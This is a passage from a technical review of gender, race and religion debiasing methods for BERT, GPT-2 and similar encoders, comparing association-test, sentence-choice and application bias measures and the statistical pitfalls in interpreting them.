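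Meade and colleagues do not say how many directions SentenceDebias removed, so the race scores cannot confirm this explanation. The religion scores fit it well. In BERT, scores on the Muslim tests stayed the same while scores on the Jewish tests changed by 0.07 and 0.19, as they would if the removed direction separated Jewish words from the other two groups. In ALBERT, scores on Religion-2 and Religion-2b fell by almost the same amount, 0.386 and 0.385. Removing a direction that separated Christian words from both other groups would have that effect, because both tests use the same Christian words. RoBERTa's scores on these two tests also changed by similar amounts, −0.325 and −0.311. Changes in effect size track changes in the gap only roughly, so these patterns support the explanation but do not prove it.

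### The favourable and unfavourable words

The two Muslim tests use identical religious terms, yet in ALBERT one score rose slightly while the other fell by almost half. The tests differ only in their words for good and bad. Religion-1 has eight of each, such as "joyful" and "hurtful", while Religion-2 has 25, such as "health" and "poison". The lists share only "happy" and "abuse".

This is consistent with the projection rule, under which the gap remains if the evaluative words have no component in the removed direction, even when the groups differ greatly along that direction. Removing a religion direction affected the longer list more, possibly because that list includes "heaven", "miracle" and "paradise".

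GPT-2's race scores show the same influence more clearly. SentenceDebias changed their average only from 0.448 to 0.421, but the individual scores moved a long way:

| Test | Groups appear as | Evaluative words per list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names | 25 | 0.431† | 0.922† |
| 4 | Names | 25 | 0.133 | 0.657† |
| 3b | Terms | 25 | 0.243† | 0.427† |
| 5 | Names | 8 | 0.696† | 0.281 |
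| 5b | Terms | 8 | 0.370† | 0.223 |

Scores rose on all three tests with the longer lists and fell on both tests with the shorter lists, whether the tests used names or terms. Tests 4 and 5 use the same names, yet someone who ran only one of them would report either that debiasing had worked (Test 5) or that it had created a bias (Test 4). The removed direction may also have been one of the few that dominate GPT-2's embeddings, in which case the changes in score would have little to do with race.

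### Other erasure methods on the same tests

Later researchers ran the same race tests on BERT with other ways of removing a subspace. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, shrink directions instead of deleting them. They collect the embeddings of listed words in real sentences as the columns of a matrix X, and calculate

R = XXᵀ / n  and  C = R (R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

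Multiplying an embedding by I − C, where C is the conceptor, debiases it. With the default α = 1, this multiplies the embedding's component along a given direction by 1/(1 + s), where s is the mean square of the listed words' components along that direction. The component shrinks to a tenth of its size if s = 9, but keeps about 91% of it if s = 0.1.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, tested spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL calculates the covariance between a sentence's embedding x and a code z for the sentence's group, A = E[xzᵀ]. It uses a singular value decomposition of A to find the directions of x that vary most with the group, and removes them. They also tested SAL without group labels, using k-means clusters of the sentences in place of the groups.

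| Test on BERT | Before | Conceptor | SAL, true groups | SAL, k-means clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, names | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| 4, names | 0.901 | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| 5, names | 0.887 | 0.946 | 0.894 | 1.013 |
| 3b, terms | 0.469 | 0.209 | 0.357 | 0.373 |
| 5b, terms | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.431 | 0.436 |

The split between names and terms seen earlier also appears for race. Like INLP, every method in the table lowered the scores on both tests that use terms. None lowered the score on a test that uses names by more than 0.02, and all of those scores stayed significant.

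Removing too few directions does not explain the results on the tests with names. INLP trained 80 classifiers in succession, and SAL removes as many directions as A contains, which covers every difference between the group averages in its training sentences. A short word list can also affect the scores, though it may still be a poor guide to names. The conceptor list has only eight words, all of which are also in the survey's list, and it cut the score on Test 3b by more than half.

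The most likely remaining cause is that names carry their associations in directions that aren't found using words such as "africa" and "caucasian". Racial debiasing did carry over to new names in the earlier work by Dev and Phillips on GloVe and by Ungless and her co-authors on BERT, but both groups used names to debias.

Even the lower scores with terms may not come from removing information about race. SAL lowered them about as much with k-means clusters as with the true racial groups, so unless the clusters happened to match those groups, the drop did not depend on information about race. The labels did matter for gender, where SAL lowered BERT's average from 0.620 to 0.394 with the true groups but only to 0.575 with clusters. Conceptors raise a similar doubt because they use the listed words' own embeddings, not the differences between groups. They therefore shrink whatever the words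 have in common, and part of their effect may resemble the whitening described earlier.

Shao and colleagues also ran INLP again. Their race scores matched the survey's to within 0.001, but BERT's gender average was 0.356 rather than the survey's 0.204, and the mathematics test with names (7b) stayed significant at 0.437. The survey's best result for projection, INLP's transfer from gender words to names, was therefore weaker in the second run.

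Yifei and colleagues built another conceptor that mainly shrinks the directions prominent in both the race list and the gender list. It lowered BERT's average on five tests that combine race and gender from 0.673 to 0.434, but it lowered the averages on the separate race and gender tests only from 0.620 to 0.604 and 0.591.

### How much the seed words matter

Bias scores can change with the choice of "seed words", the words that stand for a group or concept, even without debiasing. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) used ten gender pairs, including she–he and her–his, to decide whether each of 320 professions leaned male or female. It measured agreement between the pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.42 and 0.45 for three bias measures and 0.29 for a fourth. English marks gender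 more clearly than race or religion, so seeds for race and religion are unlikely to be more stable.

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 influential papers, seven of which had reused seeds from earlier work. As an example, Antoniak and Mimno asked which portray women more negatively, reviews of romance novels or reviews of history books and biographies. They measured how close six published sets of female words were to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on each kind of review. Some sets showed no clear difference between the genres, while others showed a large one.

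They also scored, from 0 to 1, how far apart two seed sets lie along the direction meant to separate them. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, two lists of surnames for Black and white Americans scored only 0.05, which is unsurprising because both lists contain Harris and Robinson. Lists for Asian and Caucasian people scored 0.91. Their opening words match the survey's race list in the same order, so the survey's list can mark a clear contrast, at least in word vectors, but none of the seven race tests measures that contrast.

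How words are matched across groups also matters. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, so that "man" was no longer paired with "woman", the single dominant direction disappeared. Shuffling also changed the results for matched Christian and Muslim words. SentenceDebias depends on such matches because it replaces each word with its counterpart, and "america" and "china" are much less natural counterparts than "church" and "mosque".

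Antoniak and Mimno studied measurement, not debiasing. Yifei and colleagues supply the missing comparison for gender, with three word lists and three sources of sentences. BERT's average over the six gender tests was 0.620 before debiasing, and these are the averages afterwards:

| Debiasing words | Brown Corpus (mixed genres) | Film reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 common gender terms | 0.464 | 0.488 | 0.580 |
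| 388 gender terms, some rare | 0.386 | 0.387 | 0.507 |
| 7,578 given names | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.612 |

The same list of names lowered the average by more than a third with sentences from the Brown Corpus and by about 1% with sentences from Reddit. With Brown sentences, the three tests that use names averaged lower after debiasing with the 388 gender terms (0.40) than after debiasing with names (0.48). Adding names to the race list might therefore help less than the mismatch suggests, and the result could depend just as much on the sentences that contain the names.

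## Retraining on altered text: one model, opposite verdicts

Unlike projection, retraining changes the encoder's weights, so every embedding can move in any direction and the results are harder to interpret. Two research groups retrained the same BERT with the same method, and one ended with a science/arts score of 0.025 while the other ended with 0.831. In another case, a retrained GPT-2, almost certainly the same model in each test, looked more biased than the original on gender and less biased on race and religion.

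### Swapped words and extra dropout

In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), a program takes ordinary text and swaps words using a list of pairs, so "he grabbed the syringe" becomes "she grabbed the syringe". The encoder then trains on the altered text with its usual objective, such as predicting hidden words. If "doctor" appears equally often with "he" and "she", those frequencies give the encoder no basis for favoring either pronoun. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) presents a newer version of CDA.

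Two-sided CDA trains on both the original and the swapped sentences, while one-sided CDA trains only on the swapped ones. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that one-sided CDA had larger effects but sometimes overcorrected, linking occupations to the opposite gender.

CDA changes only the words on its list. "John became an executive" contains no gender word, so the sentence stays as it is and still links a male name with a career.

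Webster and colleagues also proposed debiasing BERT with dropout, which developers normally use to stop a network from memorizing its training data. BERT's standard setting switches off 10% of its internal values at each training step. They raised this share to 15% for the attention weights, which control how much the words in a sentence influence each other, and to 20% for the values that pass between layers. They then trained BERT further on Wikipedia. They reasoned that interrupting attention would weaken associations between words. Dropout needs no word list, so it doesn't target any particular group.

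They measured both methods with DisCo, a test in which the model fills the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied [blank] at college". The score is the average number of answers per template that differ significantly between male and female subjects. The subjects are names in one version of the test and terms such as "the poetess" in the other.

| DisCo on BERT-large | Original | CDA | Dropout |
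|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

CDA nearly eliminated the differences for terms but hardly changed them for names, which were not on its list of words to swap. Dev and Phillips had found a similar pattern in word vectors trained on swapped text. Dropout lowered both scores on BERT-large, but on ALBERT-large CDA and dropout each raised both scores.

In another experiment, Webster and colleagues replaced only names beginning with the letters A to M, each with a name of the same gender, the opposite gender or a random gender. They then tested names from both halves of the alphabet.

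| DisCo version | Original | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Terms | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Random swaps lowered the score by 69% on the swapped names, but by only 20% on unseen names and 27% on the terms. The same-gender swaps are a control, because replacing one woman's name with another's leaves the gender information in place. They still lowered the A–M score by 1.4, about half the drop from random swaps. Much of the improvement on the swapped names may therefore come from shuffling names or from extra training, rather than from weakening the link with gender.

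### The same BERT, retrained three times

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, retrained the base version of BERT with CDA and with dropout, as Meade and colleagues had done for their survey. The two groups' scores for the original BERT agree to within 0.001 on all six gender tests. They evidently measured in the same way, so the differences between their retrained models must come from the training. As before, † marks scores that were significant at the 0.01 level:

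| Test | Original | CDA, Jeoung and Diesner | CDA, survey | Dropout, Jeoung and Diesner | Dropout, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, names | 0.931† | 0.785† | 0.846† | 0.889† | 1.136† |
| 6b, terms | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.186 | 0.277 | 0.317 |
| 7, terms | −0.124 | −0.512 | −0.278 | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| 7b, names | 0.936† | 1.238† | 1.342† | 0.849† | 1.179† |
| 8, terms | 0.782† | 0.025 | 0.831† | 0.594† | 0.879† |
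| 8b, names | 0.858† | 0.673† | 0.849† | 0.945† | 0.939† |
| Average of absolute values | 0.620 | 0.553 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.765 |

The two CDA models differ most on Test 8, where one model's score fell almost to 0 and the other's rose slightly. Their average scores also moved in opposite directions, so one group's results suggest that CDA reduces gender bias, while the other group's suggest that CDA increases it.

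On the mathematics tests, the score with terms fell and the score with names rose in both models, widening the gap between the two scores from 1.06 to 1.75 in one model and to 1.62 in the other. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that swapping pronouns does not affect the gender associations of names. That would explain why the score with names didn't fall, but not why it rose.

Several differences in training could explain the disagreement on Test 8. Jeoung and Diesner used WikiText-2, about two million words from selected Wikipedia articles. Meade and colleagues used a tenth of English Wikipedia and trained for 2,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or about a million in total. They also kept the original sentences alongside the swapped ones. Jeoung and Diesner do not report whether they did the same, or how many steps they trained for. One-sided training, which leaves out the originals, would fit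 their results, since it tends to overcorrect and their scores on Tests 7 and 8 fell furthest. But with only one model per group, random variation in training could also explain the disagreement.

Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, retrained the same BERT a third time, before adapting the methods to Maltese. They made five passes over a sample of Wikipedia. These are the three groups' averages, all from a starting value of 0.620:

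| Retrained by | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Meade and colleagues | 0.722 | 0.765 |
| Jeoung and Diesner | 0.553 | 0.621 |
| Galea and Borg | 0.752 | 0.538 |

Each method raised the average SEAT score in one group's experiments and lowered it in another's. Galea and Borg write that CDA lowered the SEAT scores of their English models, but their table shows a rise for BERT. Only multilingual BERT improved, from 1.030 to 0.563. They also tried several dropout rates and appear to report the most successful ones, which makes dropout look more effective than it would at a rate chosen in advance.

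Later papers often rely on the survey's version alone. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) compares a new method with gender averages of 0.722 for CDA and 0.765 for dropout, which match the survey's to three decimal places. The new method's advantage would be smaller against Galea and Borg's dropout model.

### GPT-2: worse on gender, better on race and religion

Dropout uses no word list, so Meade and colleagues had no reason to train separate dropout models for gender, race and religion. Their results indicate that they trained only one per encoder. For each category, they report how often a model prefers a sensible word to an unrelated one, and GPT-2 with dropout scored 90.40% in all three. With dropout, each of the other three encoders also had the same score in every category. McGill NLP's *Bias Bench*, the survey's online leaderboard, has a single entry for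 BERT with dropout. Its average SEAT score, 0.586, matches the average of the survey's pooled gender, race and religion scores for BERT with dropout.

These are GPT-2's average absolute scores:

| Category | Original | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, six tests | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| Race, seven tests | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Religion, four tests | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

Dropout appears to have made GPT-2 four times as biased when judged only by the gender tests, but to have removed about two thirds of the bias when judged only by the race or religion tests. The number of significant scores rose from zero to three on gender, but fell from five to one on race and from one to zero on religion.

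CDA should have produced three models, one for each word list. But in GPT-2 its language scores are also identical across categories, at 90.36%, while in the other three encoders they differ. Either the researchers scored one CDA model in all three categories or someone copied a number, so the CDA scores for race and religion call for some caution.

On gender, the two methods gave almost the same result test by test:

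| Test | Original | CDA, survey | Dropout, survey | CDA, Jeoung and Diesner | Dropout, Jeoung and Diesner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, names | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| 6b, terms | 0.003 | −0.034 | −0.040 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| 7, terms | −0.023 | 0.898† | 0.866† | 0.862† | 0.850† |
| 7b, names | 0.002 | 0.874† | 0.873† | 0.933† | 0.819† |
| 8, terms | −0.224 | 0.516† | 0.527† | 0.501† | 0.486† |
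| 8b, names | −0.287 | 0.396 | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.092 |

The survey's CDA and dropout scores never differ by more than 0.032, although one model saw swapped gender words and the other did not. Jeoung and Diesner's two models, also trained on different text, moved in much the same way. All four models were trained further on Wikipedia text, so that training is a better explanation than the swapping. The dropout models' training was close to ordinary further training, because their dropout rate rose only from GPT-2's usual 0.10 to 0.15. A model trained further on unaltered text at the usual rate would settle the question, but neither group reports one.

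Further training may have raised the scores by exposing an association GPT-2 already had, rather than by making the model more biased. Whitening GPT-2's embeddings, without any retraining, had also raised the mathematics and science scores from below 0 to well above it. The gap between names and terms doesn't explain the rise, since Tests 7 and 7b rose by almost the same amount.

### A significant score is not a significant change

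Each † mark comes from a permutation test on a single encoder, so it does not indicate whether two encoders' scores differ significantly. Jeoung and Diesner describe the decreases on Test 6 as significant for all their debiasing methods. With dropout, for example, BERT's score fell from 0.931 to 0.889. Both scores are significantly above 0, but nobody tested whether the decrease of 0.042 is significant.

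Comparing the marks before and after retraining doesn't show how much a score changed. In the survey, dropout cut BERT's score on race Test 5 from 0.887 to 0.417, but the score kept its mark. CDA raised ALBERT's score on ABW-2 from 0.410 to 0.530, a change about a quarter as large, and the score gained a mark.

A test of the change has to allow for chance in the choice of words. Bootstrapping the word lists does this, provided that the tester scores both encoders on the same resampled lists and records the difference each time. Using the same lists for both makes the test more sensitive. If the two scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ across the lists, the standard deviation of their difference is

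√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.19, and a drop of 0.4 would be fairly convincing. With separate lists, the correlation would be 0 and the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the same drop could easily be chance. For SEAT, the tester should draw whole words rather than individual sentences, because the eight sentences about Adam are not independent.

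Drechsel and Herbold calculated each interval for a single model, and two such intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison would find a reliable change. Some newer evaluations test differences directly. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses approximate randomization, which repeatedly shuffles results between two conditions and checks how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

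Even a reliable difference between two encoders may come from chance in training rather than from the debiasing method. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five copies each of BERT-base and BERT-large from scratch. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. On several SEAT tests, some copies scored above 0 and others below, and statistical significance varied from copy to copy. Yet the copies did almost equally well on ordinary tasks. For example, the BERT-base copies averaged 91.2% accuracy in classifying film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

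Aribandi and colleagues suggest that BERT's training rewards accurate word prediction but does not determine the directions of its sentence vectors. They advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the copy of the model they tested.

Copies retrained from the same public BERT start with the same weights, so they probably vary less than copies trained from scratch, but the variation may still matter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models trained further on the same instructions with three seeds. On some biases, one seed gave a score near 0 and another a much higher one, although averages over the seeds were more reliable. Meade and colleagues also retrained their CDA and dropout models with three seeds, but they report the results only for StereoSet, a sentence-choice test, not for SEAT.

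Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, show what a fuller test looks like. They trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, then trained each copy further with CDA. Their bias measure was how closely a system's choices about whom a pronoun refers to follow the real share of women in 60 occupations. Their test, the Multi-Bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with repeats allowed.
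2. Draw 60 occupations in the same way.
3. Calculate the average bias with and without CDA for those seeds and occupations, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which CDA did not reduce the bias.

The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), which is good evidence that CDA reduced bias on this measure. But correlations for the original copies ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so comparing one original copy with one separately trained CDA copy could have shown a large drop or even an increase.

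It matters that both the seeds and the occupations are resampled. Sellam and colleagues compared further training on swapped text with training on it from the start. Training on it from the start gave a lower correlation, 0.192 compared with 0.256, but the p-value was 0.132 when both were resampled. Resampling only the seeds would have given 0.005, and resampling only the occupations 0.053. Their proof covers scores that are averages over test items, which SEAT's effect size is not, though they expect the method to work more widely.

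### After training on another corpus

Jeoung and Diesner also trained their models further on online comments. One of their collections, RtGender, contains responses to posts on Facebook, TED and Reddit, with labels for the gender of each post's author. Afterwards, the original BERT scored −0.268 on the career/family test with names, while the CDA version scored 1.963, close to the maximum of 2. On its own, this looks like a spectacular failure of debiasing. The models' accuracy on the RtGender task suggests another explanation:

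| Model after RtGender | Task accuracy | Test 6, names | Test 6b, terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.570 | −0.268 | 0.227 |
| BERT, CDA | 0.747 | 1.963† | 1.895† |
| BERT, dropout | 0.558 | 0.912† | 0.391† |
| GPT-2 | 0.698 | 1.359† | 0.893† |
| GPT-2, CDA | 0.716 | 1.516† | 1.242† |
| GPT-2, dropout | 0.703 | 1.554† | 0.976† |

The four most accurate models have the four highest scores on both tests, whether or not they were debiased. If the task was to predict the gender labels, a model that learned it would separate male from female more sharply. The BERT with CDA may have scored 1.963 because it learned the task and the other two BERTs mostly did not. This explanation is tentative because there are only six models, with one training run each.

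The other collection, Jigsaw, contains comments labeled as toxic or not. After BERT was trained on it, its six gender scores averaged 0.550 without debiasing and 0.551 with CDA, but some individual scores differed widely. On the mathematics and science tests with terms, the original BERT scored 1.035 and 0.539, while the CDA version scored −0.626 and −0.729. On the same tests with names, the CDA version scored 0.663 and 0.586. It therefore associated mathematics and science with words for women but with the names of men.

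## The same debiased models on sentence-choice tests and in applications

Association tests measure bias in an encoder's vectors, but users care about the words a model predicts or the decisions it makes. Meade and colleagues also ran their debiased models on two sentence-choice tests, which measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype. The results often contradicted the association scores. Other researchers compared association scores with errors in practical tasks and found a link in some settings, mainly when the test and the task used the same words.

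### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains test sentences about gender, professions, race and religion. In the part that the survey used, each item is a sentence with a blank, such as "our housekeeper is [blank]", and three candidate words. One fits a stereotype ("Mexican"), one goes against it ("American") and one makes no sense ("computer"). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped word a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped word. The ideal is 50%, which means no overall preference, although a model with strong preferences that cancel out would also score 50%. A separate language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible word to the senseless one, ideally 100%.

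*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences on nine types of bias. American crowdworkers wrote the pairs, and five other workers checked each one. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify the group, as in "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" in place of "trailers". Again, the ideal score is 50%.

There are two ways to score such a pair. The original method keeps the group word fixed and measures how probable the model finds the shared words. Meade and colleagues instead hid the group word and compared the probabilities of "trailers" and "mansions" in the blank. Bayes' rule connects the two:

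P(shared | trailers) / P(shared | mansions) = [P(trailers | shared) / P(mansions | shared)] ÷ [P(trailers) / P(mansions)]

The survey's version leaves out the last ratio, so its scores also depend on how common each group word is in general. Debiasing can change this ratio directly. For example, swapping "he" and "she" in the training text makes the two words about equally common, which could change the score even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same.

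### Three sets of scores for the same models

These are the survey's results for gender. The association score is the average absolute effect size over the six gender tests. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Association score (ideal 0) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.47 |
| BERT, CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.10 |
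| BERT, dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.20 |
| BERT, INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.15 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.48 |
| BERT, Self-Debias | not applicable | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 |
| GPT-2, dropout | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.4 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 |
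| GPT-2, Self-Debias | not applicable | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.9 |

INLP and SentenceDebias improved all three bias scores on BERT. On GPT-2, SentenceDebias gave the best StereoSet score of any method, but it more than doubled the average association score and the perplexity. GPT-2 had almost no measured gender bias on the association tests before debiasing, while its measured bias on StereoSet was higher than BERT's.

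For race, INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 67.96, so the model chose the stereotyped sentence in about 29 more of the roughly 515 pairs. BERT's association score and StereoSet score also rose slightly. The increase of 29 pairs is significant at the 0.05 level unless the model switched its choice in more than about 220 pairs. This threshold assumes that, by chance, switches in either direction are equally likely, which gives the net change a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of switches.

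The three scores diverged most on GPT-2 after SentenceDebias for religion. The association score rose from 0.376 to 0.547, which suggests more bias, while the StereoSet score improved from 63.26 to 59.62. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 62.86 to 35.24, so the model went from preferring stereotyped sentences to preferring anti-stereotyped ones by a wider margin. Meade and colleagues attribute such swings to the small size of CrowS-Pairs, which has only 105 religion pairs. But the standard error for a sample that size is about 5 points, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain a drop of almost 28.

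The survey gives all three scores for 24 debiased versions of BERT and GPT-2, across gender, race and religion. All three scores moved in the same direction for only eight versions, six towards less bias and two towards more. If each score had moved up or down at random, we would expect this for six versions. Many of the changes are tiny, so the count exaggerates how much the scores disagree, but it gives little support for using one score to predict another.

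### Reaching 50% by getting worse at language

A model that chose between the two words at random would score 50% on StereoSet in the long run, although it would be useless as a language model. A debiasing method can therefore improve the score by damaging the model. If a share q of the model's choices became random, the score would change to

new score = 50 + (1 − q) × (old score − 50)

General damage that makes GPT-2 choose at random explains only about one point of the 6.6-point improvement in its stereotype score, from 62.65 to 56.05. Random choices would also pull the language modelling score towards 50%, but that score fell only from 91.01 to 87.43, which corresponds to random choices on about 9% of items (q ≈ 0.09). With that q, the stereotype score would still be about 61.5. A drop to 56.05 from random choices alone would require a q of about 0.52.

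However, telling "housekeeper" apart from "computer" is much easier than telling apart two sensible words, so a damaged model may lose the finer distinction first. GPT-2's perplexity of 65.5 suggests that SentenceDebias seriously damaged it. Perplexity can also worsen while the language modelling score improves. INLP raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 42.5 but slightly improved its language modelling score, to 91.62.

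### Self-Debias

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) introduced Self-Debias, which calculates the probability of each possible next word twice. The second time, it adds a prompt that encourages biased text, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender." If the prompt makes a word more likely, Self-Debias lowers that word's probability in the real output. The paper presents this as a way to reduce bias but not eliminate it.

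Self-Debias improved BERT's and GPT-2's scores on both sentence-choice tests for gender, race and religion. GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for race, for example, fell from 59.69 to 53.29. Meade and colleagues call it the strongest of the five methods. But Self-Debias leaves the embeddings unchanged, so someone who ran only SEAT would conclude that it does nothing. That would be correct for a search engine or classifier that uses the embeddings, but wrong for a program that uses the model to write text.

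### Do association scores predict unequal treatment?

Sentence-choice tests are still some distance from real uses. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT scores directly with application measures, across hundreds of trained models. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Train word vectors with word2vec or fastText, which also builds vectors from fragments of words.
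2. Make the vectors less biased or, by running the same method in reverse, more biased. One method removed selected sentences from the training text, and another moved finished word vectors closer together or further apart.
3. Measure each set of vectors with WEAT.
4. Train a system for a task on the vectors, without letting the training change them, and measure how unequally it treats different groups.

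One task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", in versions that fit or go against occupational stereotypes. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

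WEAT scores did not consistently rise and fall with bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the clearest link in coreference with word2vec, where the correlation was significant, moderate and positive for both precision and recall. Coreference with fastText showed no significant correlation. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship, though for recall the correlation was positive when the researchers changed the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text. In Spanish, neither bias against women nor bias against migrants showed a positive correlation overall.

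The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which show that the correlation is unreliable, not that it never exists. A correlation was also most likely in coreference, because WEAT and WinoBias both use common words for careers.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested this explanation by rerunning the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlations with WinoBias became moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection remained weak or absent. Even for WinoBias, a WEAT score of 0, which indicates no measured bias, corresponded to a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

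In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) compared five encoder language models, such as BERT, on several association and probability measures and on three application measures. Two of the three used WinoBias. The third used BiasInBios, in which a system predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and measured how much more often the system was right for one gender than for the other.

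Delobelle and colleagues found no general relationship between the two kinds of measure, but the version of SEAT that uses word vectors correlated strongly with BiasInBios. They say that most correlations with BiasInBios were negative, and that they expected this because its score rises with bias. The sign is puzzling for SEAT, because its effect size also rises with bias. A useful SEAT score should therefore correlate positively with BiasInBios, unless they reversed one of the scales.

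Five models are also very few for a correlation. With five independent points, a coefficient must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so a study this small could easily miss a real relationship. Delobelle and colleagues recommend measuring bias in the application itself, alongside a few measures of the model.

Some evidence also suggests that bias in a model's vectors can cause bias in applications. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, changed its bias in downstream tasks.

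### A measure that worked better than WEAT

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) debiased the training data for a task, trained RoBERTa on it, and checked how the model's embeddings had changed. They used CEAT, the version of WEAT that takes its sentences from Reddit, and compression, which measures how easily a classifier can read gender from the embeddings.

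A classifier used in this way is called a probe. Compression is higher when the probe learns to predict gender from fewer examples. Recording the gender labels of n people takes n bits without the probe. With the probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label after training only on earlier examples. If the total is L bits, compression is n / L. A higher value means that gender is easier to extract.

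In coreference resolution, compression explained 82% of the variance in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, while CEAT explained 25%. Neither measure did well in occupation prediction, where compression explained 4.9% of the variance in the total gap between women and men in correct classifications, and CEAT explained 2.2%.

Orgad and colleagues suspected that some of the debiasing was superficial, so they froze each trained encoder and retrained only the final decision-making layer on the original biased data. In this table, task bias is the correlation across occupations between the share of women and the gap in how often the system correctly classifies women and men.

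| Training data for RoBERTa | CEAT | Compression | Task bias | Task bias after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Biographies repeated to balance genders | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Biographies dropped to balance genders | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gender words removed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies seemed to work best, but most of the bias returned when the final layer was retrained. The compression score had hardly changed after debiasing, which correctly suggested that gender was still easy to extract from the embeddings. CEAT was almost the same for three of the four models and did not show this. After retraining, compression's R² for the total gap rose from 0.049 to 0.449, while CEAT's rose only to 0.036.

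In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's encoder untouched and trained only the final layer on the balanced data. Task bias was just 0.15. No test of the embeddings could have detected that improvement, because the embeddings had not changed.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that compression had an important advantage over CEAT in this comparison, because they calculated it on the same data as the application measures, while CEAT used unrelated text. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the analysis with compression measured on a different dataset, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). Much of compression's success may therefore come from being measured on the task's own text, and an association test built from that text might also do better.

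### Why probes weaken on ordinary text

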